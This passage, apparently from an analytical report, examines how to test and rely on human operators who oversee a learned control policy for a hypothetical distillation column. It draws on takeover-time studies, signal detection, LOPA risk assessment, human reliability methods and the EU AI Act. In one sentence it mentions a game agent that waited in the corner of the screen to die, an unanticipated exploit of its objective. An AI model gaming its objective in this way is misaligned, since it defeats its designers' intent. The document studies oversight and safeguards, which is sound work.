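| Self-control | Whether the operator notices faults as quickly in the seventh hour of a shift as in the first |
| Fitting intentions | Whether an operator who has recognised a fault still overrides when this will cost production |

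Separate measurements are useful because the remedies differ. An operator who misread the situation may need another gauge, while one who was drowsy may need shorter shifts.

Intentions are the hardest to observe. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts, which would arise on the column if the operator earned a bonus for saving steam. They also point out that having to justify decisions can make people more attentive, but having to file a report after every override may discourage them from overriding. Operators may also hold back for fear that the system will turn out to have been right, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). A tester could present the same fault with and without the reporting form and compare how often operators step in. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a motivating, satisfying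 job makes good intentions more likely, though designers can't rule out bad ones.

Records of conversations help in testing whether operators can do the job. In the air-traffic example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), controllers can accept, modify or override a recommendation, and the system logs their actions and what they say to pilots and supervisors. At the Yokkaichi plant, operators phoned to ask whether they were allowed to stop the AI, and a log of valve positions alone would not have shown their doubts.

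### How operators lose the ability

Operators who meet all four conditions on their first day may not meet them a year later. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system works well, it is rational for its operator to attend to something else. If nothing bad follows, inattention can become a habit, which the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

Over-reliance can affect even people who are paying attention. EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms, each with a category suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. They had the expertise and could see the images, so lack of information can't explain the errors. The column operator receives no written advice, but a policy that moves the valves smoothly may have a similar effect. As one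 remedy, Sterz and colleagues discuss having people form their own view before they see the system's output. This seems to reduce over-reliance, although people like such systems less.

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that the more a system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness decline, which leaves the operator least prepared when it matters most. She called this an irony of automation, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) restates it. Much of the paper's recent evidence comes from people who use language models. Experienced programmers, for example, trusted a coding agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This evidence makes a similar decline in control rooms plausible but doesn't measure it.

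The TenneT study of GridOptions, the tool that compares plans for relieving congested lines, shows how hard such a decline would be to see. Viebahn and colleagues compared how three operators used the tool with the 20 steps its designers expected. The operators deviated only by sometimes skipping the last two steps, opening the substation drawing and checking the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. An expert would skip these steps to save time, but a careless operator would skip them too. A tester could tell the two apart by planting a plan whose switching actions had changed.

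Not all of the evidence shows a decline. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught automated errors, and research in which practising with deliberate errors helped people recognise errors later. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on driving as mixed. A deployer therefore has to measure any decline at its own plant.

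### What takeover times show

Researchers have timed takeovers in automated driving more often than in any control room. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a takeover request or a critical event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Almost all used driving simulators, so the results describe drivers rather than any particular kind of control software.

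The 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers given more time generally take longer, for instance to check the mirrors, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one.

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
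| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

The most important effect for anyone designing a test is that one earlier takeover in the same experiment shortened takeover time by a second, more than a third of the overall average. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition. Many of the published times therefore come from drivers who had just practised, whereas a driver on the road may not have taken over for months.

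The averages are also optimistic because they leave out cases where people never reacted, which Zhang and colleagues note sometimes happened. Those cases matter most for safety because crashes depend on the slowest responses, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep. The meta-analysis also did not measure how well people took over, and some of its studies found hazardous fast responses, such as severe braking.

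*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and likewise warns against designing for the average. In one study it reviewed, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds (standard deviation 1.84) to respond to a non-urgent request. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common curve with a long tail of high values, about one such driver in a hundred would need more than 10 seconds. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite had judged 10 seconds to be enough time.

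Takeover times in real cars can differ greatly from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers. They regard the gap as a reason for caution about simulators, but drivers working for a manufacturer may also have been expecting trouble. They also report that outcomes improve as the warning time rises above what a driver needs, then worsen if it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm.

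These times do not apply to a distillation column, whose operator has minutes to respond. Practice and expectation probably still have effects in the same direction, though perhaps not of the same size, and both make operators perform better in a test than in ordinary work.

### Misses and false interventions

A test has to count both missed faults and false interventions, because an operator can avoid all misses by intervening every minute and all false interventions by never intervening. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of how people pick out a signal from noise, distinguishes between an operator's ability to tell faults from normal operation and their readiness to act.

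Suppose that each time the column operator checks the screen, it gives an impression of strangeness that can be scored as a number. On a healthy column the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On a faulty one the mean is $d'$, so a larger $d'$ makes faults easier to recognise. The operator intervenes when the score exceeds a threshold $k$. Then

$$\text{miss rate} = \Phi(k - d') \qquad \text{false intervention rate} = 1 - \Phi(k)$$

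where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. If a fault is present in a share $p$ of checks and the two errors are equally costly, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

$$k = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'} \ln \frac{1-p}{p}$$

For an operator with $d' = 2$, the results are as follows.

| Checks with a fault | Best threshold | Misses | False interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
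| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The operator's eyesight, knowledge and alertness are the same in all three rows, and only the frequency of faults differs. An operator who misses 16 per cent of faults in a test where half the checks contain one would miss 90 per cent where one check in 100 does. This is one reason why tests with frequent faults overstate operators' ability. Operators in such tests also get practice and come to expect faults, as in the driving studies, and having something to do every few minutes keeps them alert.

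A missed fault on a real column costs far more than a needless switch to the fallback controller. If a missed fault costs 100 times as much and one check in 100 contains a fault, the best threshold returns to about 1 and the miss rate to about 16 per cent. But the operator would then make about 19 needless interventions for every fault caught, which few managers would accept. Real operators don't calculate thresholds, so the model predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

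The model also helps a deployer choose a remedy. An operator who catches 84 per cent of faults with 16 per cent false interventions has the same $d'$ as one who catches 50 per cent with 2.3 per cent. If the second operator misses too many faults, the deployer can ask for earlier intervention and stop penalising false interventions. If both kinds of error are too common, the operator needs a better display or better training.

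### A test for the column

The tester first chooses faults that the operator is supposed to catch, such as a dirty condenser, a stuck level sensor that an independent gauge would reveal, and a policy that holds the pressure just below the relief valve's limit. Some of these faults should trigger no alarm, because a test in which every fault triggers one measures only how fast operators respond to alarms. The tester also includes episodes in which the system is working correctly but looks odd, such as a large but correct valve movement, to see whether operators interrupt them.

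Showing false readings to the only person in charge of a live column is unsafe, because they might cut the steam to a plant that is running normally. The test needs either a simulator that runs for whole shifts or a second operator who has the true readings and control of the column. People who know they are in a simulator may be more alert than usual, so simulator results are probably a best case.

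For each fault, the tester records whether the operator noticed it, when, what the operator did and whether the column stayed within its limits. A late response counts as a miss. With the dirty condenser, an operator who acts after 26 of the 30 available minutes has missed the fault, because the plant needs 5 minutes to respond. Operators who never respond stay in the results. The tester counts false interventions per shift, since healthy operation doesn't divide naturally into trials.

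The deployer also needs enough trials. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that such a result leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials, none missed | Miss rate is below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
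| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Operators who catch every fault in 30 trials could still have a true miss rate of almost 10 per cent. A single miss in 30 raises the upper limit on that rate to about 15 per cent, and the deployer would need about 470 trials with only one miss to support a rate below 1 per cent. These figures assume that the trials are independent. If ten operators face three faults each, and each operator tends to catch all three or none, the 30 trials may provide little more information than ten.

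Realistic fault rates make such numbers hard to reach. If each operator meets a real fault about once every two months, and the tester plants faults at the same rate, one operator would need 50 years to complete 300 trials. A company with 60 operators on similar columns could finish in ten months, although the planted faults would double the number each operator meets. A smaller deployer can't show a miss rate below 1 per cent in this way and shouldn't claim one. It can still use a short test with frequent faults to screen out bad arrangements, because operators who miss a third of the faults in such a test are unlikely to do better when faults are rare.

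Planting faults permanently might help keep operators alert, but the measured miss rate would then apply only while the planting continued.

The tester repeats the test after several months of quiet operation, using different faults so operators can't rely on memory. Each round should also include an hour of running the simulated column by hand, since the operator may need that skill if the fallback controller fails. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that deployers rotate staff and set up routines that preserve skill. To see whether such routines work, the deployer could have half the operators run the column by hand once a month and compare the two groups. Small declines in performance are hard to detect. Reliably detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10 to 20 per cent, which would double the danger, takes about 200 trials in each round.

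### Checklists or experiments

Few deployers will do all this unless someone requires it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists and experiments as ways to prove compliance.

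A checklist turns the article into items for an auditor, such as whether the overseer has received adequate training, whether someone has made them aware of their tendency to overtrust AI, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are quick, cheap and familiar to auditors. This matters to small companies with no compliance department, which might otherwise hesitate to use AI.

The invented column could pass on all three items, since it has an override button and a morning's course could cover the other two. Yet when the cooling-water pump stops, the operator has one minute to complete steps that take 13. An auditor could add an item about response time, but Langer and colleagues point out that there is no natural point at which to stop adding items.

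Experiments would show whether operators detect errors and override them. Langer and colleagues note that such experiments are expensive, require expertise in studying people, and may produce results that don't carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Some legal aims also lack an agreed right answer, because fairness has several definitions that can't all hold at once. This is less of a problem for a control policy, because experimenters know which fault they introduced, such as a stuck sensor, and can measure whether the pressure passed the limit.

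Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. But for the column, the checklist's result is clear but wrong. It would be safer to decide whether an experiment is necessary based on how severe a missed fault would be. The deployer should also set the pass mark beforehand because, as Langer and colleagues warn, people can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight.

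### AI4REALNET's protocol

Marot and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no standard protocol existed for testing AI assistants for power grids. They proposed giving operators tasks of increasing difficulty, measuring performance and usability, and asking questions afterwards to see what the operators had learned. The AI4REALNET project has since written a protocol with 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. According to CORDIS, it covers the AI's technical performance, robustness and safety, and the best balance between AI and human. Programs called perturbation agents simulate cyberattacks and failures, and evaluators measure how well the system recovers. Evaluators also assess operators' workload, trust and user experience through the project's InteractiveAI interface.

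Under AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, two validation campaigns are to produce all the results. The project's official report for the year to September 2025 describes the protocol but gives no scores. In February 2026, Bessa said the partners planned to integrate the software components at RTE in April, with a last release in March 2027.

The project also funded the TenneT study, in which operators reported low workload but never had to deal with a poor recommendation. Ratings of trust and workload can't replace a count of missed faults, and operators with high trust may even miss more of them.

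Evaluators could plant the faults for such a count by running the perturbation agents unannounced while a person supervised. If four of the 12 scenarios concerned power grids, and TenneT's eight users each went through all four without missing a fault, those 32 trials would support a miss rate below about 9 per cent. That limit would be higher if some operators were much better than others.

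## Whether oversight can stand in for a formal risk assessment

Suppose a deployer has tested its operators and can show that they miss fewer than one in ten dangerous faults. Whether that is good enough depends on how often such faults occur, what happens when one is missed, and which other safeguards remain. In a formal risk assessment, experts answer those questions in writing, which takes weeks of their time. A deployer with capable operators may wonder whether it could do without one. An assessment of the hypothetical distillation column shows what the deployer would give up.

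### Assessing the column

Many process engineers use layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. It estimates how often an accident would happen with all the safeguards in place and compares the result with a target frequency, as Chambers explains in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (2016).

The risk assessment team first identifies hazards by asking what would happen if each reading were too high, too low or changing too fast. If the pressure is too high and nothing relieves it, the vessel can rupture. If the level is too high, the relief valve may release hot liquid instead of vapour. Engineers asking these questions at a desk would discover the danger to a contractor standing below the valve, which an operator watching the screen would miss because it doesn't show where the discharge pipe points.

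A rupture could kill several people, so suppose the company sets a target for each column of 0.00001 ruptures a year, or one in 100,000 years. At that rate, a company with 1,000 columns would expect a rupture every century, so the target is less strict than it looks for a single column.

Next, the engineers estimate how often the policy will cause dangerous pressure. Suppose they settle on 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. This is close to the lowest rate that the British regulator HSE allows anyone to claim for an ordinary control system, which is $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year. A designer who claims a lower rate has to treat the policy as a safety system and demonstrate its reliability to a much higher standard, which would be hard for a neural network.

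The engineers then count the protection layers, the independent safeguards between the fault and the harm. Each has a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it doesn't work when the column needs it. If the layers are independent, the frequency of harm is

$$f_{\text{harm}} = f_{\text{cause}} \times P_1 \times P_2 \times \dots$$

where each $P$ is one layer's probability of failure. The operator fails 1 time in 10 and the relief valve 1 time in 100, so the column ruptures $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$ times a year. That is ten times the target.

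The deployer therefore needs another layer, such as an automatic trip that shuts off the steam when the pressure gets too high. For equipment like this, Chambers gives the average probability of failure as roughly $\lambda T / 2$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and $T$ is the time between tests. A trip that develops 0.2 such faults a year and is tested once a year fails roughly 1 time in 10. With the trip, the frequency of ruptures falls to 0.00001 a year, which just meets the target.

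The risk from the hot liquid needs a separate calculation because the relief valve itself causes the harm. Without the trip, the valve opens whenever the policy causes dangerous pressure and the operator fails to respond, which happens 0.01 times a year. If the valve released liquid every time, and somebody stood below it for one hour in 100, it would burn someone 0.0001 times a year. The company would do better to reroute the discharge pipe than to ask the operator to watch more closely.

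### When the safeguards share a fault

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the policy and the operator's screen and alarm all rely on the same pressure sensor. If it sticks at a normal reading, the operator sees no problem and does nothing. The operator's probability of failure is then 1, and the frequency of ruptures rises tenfold even though the operator is as skilled and alert as before.

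Retraining can do equal damage. If a new version of the policy causes dangerous pressure once a year instead of once a decade, every later number in the calculation also rises tenfold.

| Situation | Dangerous pressure, times a year | Operator fails | Ruptures a year, no trip | Ruptures a year, with trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Operator reads the faulty sensor | 0.1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
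| Policy worse after retraining | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The table assumes that the trip has its own sensor. If the trip shares the faulty sensor, it fails too, and only the relief valve is left.

The second row also assumes that a stuck sensor causes every dangerous event. Suppose it causes only one in ten, and the operator can see the other nine. With the trip, the sensor faults contribute $0.01 \times 1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.00001$ ruptures a year and the other faults together contribute 0.000009. The total is almost twice the target. More than half of it comes from the one fault that the operator can't see, so a separate pressure gauge would help more than further training.

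The deployer may not notice the effect of retraining for some time. If the new policy causes dangerous pressure once a year on average, there is a 61 per cent chance that its first six months will pass without an event. Somebody therefore has to repeat the assessment whenever the policy changes, using simulated faults and the plant's records.

### How much an operator's response may count

The assumption that the operator fails 1 time in 10 comes from industry practice. HSE gives 1 in 10 as the typical figure for a well-designed system and 1 in 100 as the best achievable. Achieving 1 in 100 requires exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and continued monitoring to check that these arrangements work.

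Anyone who claims better than 0.1 must also meet stricter requirements. In its guidance on alarm responses, HSE then classes the alarm, the operator and the valve together as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic trip. The alarm should normally be independent of the process control system and stay in view at the highest priority. The operator needs a simple written response that never varies, and the company must state the operator workload it assumes and check that assumption.

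Some companies give operator response to an alarm no credit in LOPA, while others let it reduce the risk by a factor of up to 100, according to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013). Those that give no credit do so partly because human error rates are hard to estimate and to measure at a particular site, as *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) explains. There is still good reason to keep people among the safeguards, because an operator, unlike a simple trip, can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, as *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) points out.

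Chambers, who helped assess the LOPA studies that British fuel depots submitted, describes three situations in which HSE would refuse the credit: the operator relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm, acts through a valve that belongs to another protection layer, or has other work to do at the same time. The invented column's override and trip must therefore shut off the steam through different valves, since a single shared valve would disable both layers if it stuck.

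Another common mistake, according to Chambers, is to count the operator's failures but leave out the equipment's. If the operator responds correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the alarm and valve each work 98 per cent of the time, the layer works about 86 per cent of the time ($0.9 \times 0.98 \times 0.98$). Its probability of failure is then about 0.14, and the column with its trip misses the target by about a third.

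A deployer can support the figure of 0.1 with about 30 realistic faults and no misses, but would need about 300 to support 0.01. The figure may also go out of date. A technician can test a trip every year and repair it, but Chambers sees no easy way to show that operators stay as reliable as they were at the start.

According to Chambers, before the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, tank filling relied on operators both to control the process and to catch its errors. Afterwards, operators kept both tasks, but there was also an electromechanical final layer of protection. Operators of a learned policy leave most of the control to the policy, which makes it easier to argue that their checks are independent, but that argument fails if they see the plant only through the policy's sensors.

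### Human reliability, drivers and machines

Where a site has no records of its own, engineers can estimate an operator's error rate with human reliability analysis. One widely used method is HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique. It starts from a typical error rate for the kind of task and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely:

$$P = P_0 \prod_i \left[(E_i - 1)A_i + 1\right]$$

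Here $P_0$ is the typical rate, $E_i$ is the largest effect that a condition can have, and $A_i$, between 0 and 1, is the assessor's judgement of how far the condition applies.

HEART's error rate for moving a system to a new state by following a procedure, with some checking, is 0.003. Unfamiliarity can multiply it by up to 17 and shortage of time by up to 11. The assessor judges how far each factor applies, on a scale from 0 to 1. An assessor who chooses 0.5 for unfamiliarity and 0.3 for time pressure when rating the column's override gets $0.003 \times 9 \times 4 \approx 0.11$. A colleague who halves both judgements gets about 0.04 for the same operator. HSE warns that the method needs expert use and is open to user error, and Chambers reports that companies rarely do the task analysis that should support the numbers.

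THERP, an older method from the nuclear industry, breaks the task into steps and adjusts for people who influence each other. Suppose the deployer puts a second operator in the control room who also fails 1 time in 10. If the two were independent, both would miss a fault 1 time in 100. Under THERP's formula for high dependence, the second operator fails $(1 + 0.1)/2 = 55$ per cent of the time when the first has failed, so both miss 5.5 per cent of faults. Two people who sit together and watch the same screen are closer to high dependence than to independence, so adding the second operator improves safety much less than it would if they were independent.

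Car makers include human control in the risk assessment itself. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, rates each hazardous event by its severity, how often the driving situation arises, and its controllability, meaning the ability of the driver or others nearby to avoid harm. An event is in class C1 if at least 99 per cent of drivers could control it, C2 if at least 90 per cent could, and C3 if fewer could. Together, the ratings determine how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the system, from level A to the strictest level, D. For a life-threatening failure in a common situation, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B.

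A manufacturer can therefore do less engineering if it can show that drivers will cope. Human control does replace some technical safety here, but as part of an assessment that has already identified the failure and the situation. A rating based on attentive drivers may also be wrong for someone supervising a learned driving policy. In the studies of automated driving, holding a phone or similar device lengthened the average takeover by 1.33 seconds, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels 37 metres. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a learned policy can cause harm while working exactly as its designers trained it. The car industry covers that problem in a separate standard, ISO 21448.

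Under ISO 12100, a machine's designer reduces risk in a fixed order, first removing hazards through the design itself, then adding guards and other protective devices, and leaving only the remaining risks to warnings and instructions. An emergency stop may complement the guards but can't replace them. For the column, this means rerouting the discharge pipe, adding a pressure term to the reward and installing the trip before writing instructions for the operator.

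### A checklist for reinforcement learning

None of these methods was designed for learned policies. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist that was, called SAFE-RL. It has 17 questions under three goals: readiness for the real world, risk management, and human control. Five of the questions concern people. One is about whether an operator can take control, three are about what the operator can see, and one is about whether investigators could reconstruct a failure afterwards.

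Dearstyne and colleagues chose a list of questions because a conventional safety case, which sets out to defend the claim that a system is safe, can reinforce its writers' bias. Every answer needs supporting evidence. Three people, two of them co-authors, tried the list on projects involving small drones and ground vehicles.

One question on the list is how the system detects situations outside its training. A drone developer answered that the software computes the Mahalanobis distance between each observation and the training data. This measure accounts for which readings normally vary together, so it can also flag unusual combinations of ordinary values. Another developer had no complete answer and assumed that the drone would already have some anomaly detection. A list that exposes such an assumption is useful if somebody follows it up.

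The ground-vehicle expert marked a question about the overseer's display as not applicable because only the people training the vehicles oversaw them. Having no other oversight may be acceptable for a small vehicle in an empty yard and unacceptable on a public road. SAFE-RL isn't enough to decide whether it is acceptable, because none of its subgoals requires an estimate of how often a failure occurs or sets a target for the remaining risk. It is more useful for finding faults specific to a learned policy, which engineers can then enter as causes in a LOPA.

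### The case for relying on people

A formal risk assessment covers only the failures that people think of, and a learned policy can fail in ways that nobody anticipated. The Road Runner agent that waited in the corner of the screen to die failed in a way that its designers had not listed. Sharma and Pursiainen argue more broadly that failures in power, water and transport networks can cascade in ways that the training data doesn't cover and planners haven't imagined, and that some risks allow neither preparation nor prevention. When a hazard is not on the list, people can still interpret the situation, reframe the problem and improvise.

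Manheim and Homewood reach a similar conclusion from the theory of control. Automatic limits are enough by themselves only if engineers have formalised every relevant scenario. Otherwise, some continuing human judgement is necessary.

Supervised operation also produces evidence that no desk study can. Staff at the Yokkaichi plant learned a great deal about its policy during the six months when operators reviewed every recommendation. A deployer might reasonably think that running the policy carefully for a year would reveal more about the hazards than discussing them in meetings.

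These are good arguments for having an operator, but they don't remove the need for an assessment. Engineers can protect against the results of the policy's errors without listing every possible error. The relief valve opens at 5 bar even if nobody foresaw the cause. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 ISO report that discusses this approach, in which safety functions without any AI surround the equipment that the AI controls. The assessment has to identify the dangerous states of the column, which are far fewer than the ways a neural network could reach them. It is still weak on dangerous states that nobody recognised, and an observant operator may be the only safeguard against those.

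People also have trouble with surprises. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress, information overload and bias impair judgement in a crisis, when attention narrows and tolerance for complexity falls. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault may improvise well or badly, and nobody can predict how often they will succeed.

Operating experience accumulates too slowly to show that severe accidents are rare. As in the operators' tests, after $T$ years without a dangerous event, the rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/T$ a year. For the 35-day trial at Yokkaichi, that limit would be 31 events a year. Four years without a problem would lower it to 0.75. Supporting the invented column's figure of 0.1 would take 30 years without an event, and supporting its target of 0.00001 directly would take 300,000. Each retraining also casts doubt on whether the earlier record still applies.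 LOPA avoids the need for such a long record by breaking a very rare accident into a chain of failures common enough to estimate separately.

Supervised operation is most useful for checking those estimates. If the log records three operator overrides for high pressure in a year, the assumed rate of 0.1 is almost certainly wrong, and the engineers can correct it before a rupture.

### What an operator cannot know without an assessment

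An operator told only to watch the policy and step in if something looks wrong has to guess which readings matter. The risk assessment identifies pressure as a potential cause of rupture, which is a reason to show the operator the pressure reading even though the policy's reward doesn't include it.

The operator would also not know how quickly to act. An assessment would show that nobody can respond to a stopped pump in time, so it would not count the operator as a safeguard against that fault. Without an assessment, the deployer would find this out the first time the pump stopped.

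The expected number of interventions matters for staffing. An operator who has to act once a decade will get no practice except in a simulator, while one who has to act several times a shift can't also look after five other columns. If both jobs are described only as "monitors the policy", nobody will provide the simulator or the extra staff.

When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian on a public road in 2018, the company was relying on a person behind the wheel and had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks.

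How much detail a risk assessment needs depends on how much harm the policy could do. If the worst it can do is spoil an hour's production, a one-page assessment may be enough, and the operator can rely mainly on close supervision. But somebody has to establish that nothing worse can happen, and that requires at least a brief assessment.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green believes that human oversight can do harm by taking the place of harder questions. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some protect the decision-maker's discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. He found that none of the policies requiring meaningful input defined it.

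Green's first criticism is that people mostly can't do what the policies require. Judges in the United States often override an algorithm's advice to release defendants, usually detaining them instead, and several studies found that judges were harsher towards Black defendants than towards others with the same risk score. Police observed using live facial recognition in London judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Explanations often increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and training reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it.

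The other criticism is that lawmakers who believe a person will catch the errors approve systems they would otherwise reject, and that when something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person nearest to it. After a false match by facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief and the companies that supplied the system all blamed the investigation, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

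Green argues that an algorithm should be improved or abandoned if it needs frequent correction or leaves out something essential to the decision. The column's policy leaves out pressure, which is essential, because its reward has no term for it. A deployer that keeps the reward unchanged and tells the operator to watch the pressure is using oversight to excuse a design fault.

Much of Green's evidence concerns algorithmic advice about people, and it may not apply to a plant. Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one, so overseers face an impossible task when the algorithm predicts better than they do. The column's operator has an easier job, because someone who couldn't choose better valve positions than the policy can still see that the pressure is at 4 bar and rising. The operator also gets better feedback. A pressure gauge shows within minutes whether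 an override worked, while a judge who detains a defendant never learns what that person would have done if released.

Some of the evidence on public services is also positive. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Sterz and colleagues respond to doubts about oversight by treating risk reduction as its purpose and looking for features of the system, the person and the workplace that help or hinder it. LOPA likewise assumes that operators will sometimes fail and estimates how often.

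These replies limit the first criticism more than the second. Even a reliable operator can make a careless design look acceptable, and Green expects better oversight to make this worse where the system itself is unjust. Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing and show experimentally that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the algorithm's use. Companies with hazardous plants already face something similar. According to Chambers, HSE may reject a claim about operators if it can't verify the evidence behind it.

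### Articles 9 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires both risk management and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires the provider, usually the designer, to run a risk management system throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate them, take measures against them, and use data from operation to look for others. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and overall.

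Article 9 also sets an order of measures much like the one in machine safety. The provider eliminates or reduces risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then adds controls for those it can't eliminate, and supplies information and, where appropriate, training. Tests must use metrics and probability thresholds fixed in advance. The Act doesn't set those thresholds, so it has no equivalent of the column's target of 0.00001.

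According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the oversight the Act requires aims to prevent or minimise risks, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements. Langer and colleagues identify those requirements as Articles 9 to 13 and 15, which include risk management. The oversight must also be commensurate with the risks, and a provider cannot show that it is without having assessed them.

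Under the two articles, a provider can't skip the assessment because an operator is watching, and a favourable assessment doesn't remove the duty to make oversight possible. Article 9 requires the provider to consider the combined effect of its measures, including oversight. The weakness is that neither article specifies how much a provider may assume about the operator. A provider could assume an operator failure rate of 1 in 100 with little evidence and judge the remaining risk acceptable, whereas HSE would ask for proof.

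As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the original dates were August 2026 for most stand-alone systems and August 2027 for those in regulated products.

| Where the system is used | When Articles 9 and 14 apply |
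|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, including safety components in electricity, gas, heating, water and road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of certain regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Not directly; matching requirements are to apply under the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028 |

The same regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance, no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Because the column's policy can cause dangerous pressure, it wouldn't qualify for this exemption even if its designer described it as a way to save steam. It might still fall outside the high-risk rules, because a chemical plant isn't on the list of infrastructure, unless it is covered in another way, for instance as a safety component of a regulated product.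 A policy that switches lines on a public power grid is more likely to be covered. In both cases, the designer has to work out what a failure would do before knowing whether Article 9 applies.

Types of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly. Retraining could make the column's policy ten times more dangerous while leaving the valves, the screens and nearly all of the code unchanged, and a designer and a regulator may well disagree about whether that is a significant change.

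## Estimating how much the operator can affect the outcome

A risk assessment estimates how often the operator will fail to stop a dangerous event, not how much of the hypothetical distillation column's behavior the operator causes. Douer and Meyer designed their ResQu (responsibility quantification) model to estimate this second quantity, called causal responsibility, as a number between 0 and 1 before anything has gone wrong. The number is the share of the uncertainty about the final action that remains for someone who knows everything the automation did.

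### Entropy and the operator's share

The model measures uncertainty as entropy, a quantity from information theory. If the final action $Z$ takes each possible value $z$ with probability $p(z)$, its entropy in bits is

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z)$$

A choice between two equally likely actions has an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them occurs 90 per cent of the time, an observer can usually guess right, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the same action always occurs, the entropy is 0.

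Let $Y$ stand for everything the automation did, including its readings, its analysis and the action it chose. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about the final action that remains for an observer who knows $Y$. The model attributes all of this remaining uncertainty to the person, so the operator's share is

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

Suppose the column's policy recommends either cutting the steam or leaving it alone, each half the time, and the operator makes the final choice. The total uncertainty is 1 bit. An operator who departs from the recommendation at random in 5 per cent of cases leaves

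$$-0.05 \log_2 0.05 - 0.95 \log_2 0.95 \approx 0.29 \text{ bits}$$

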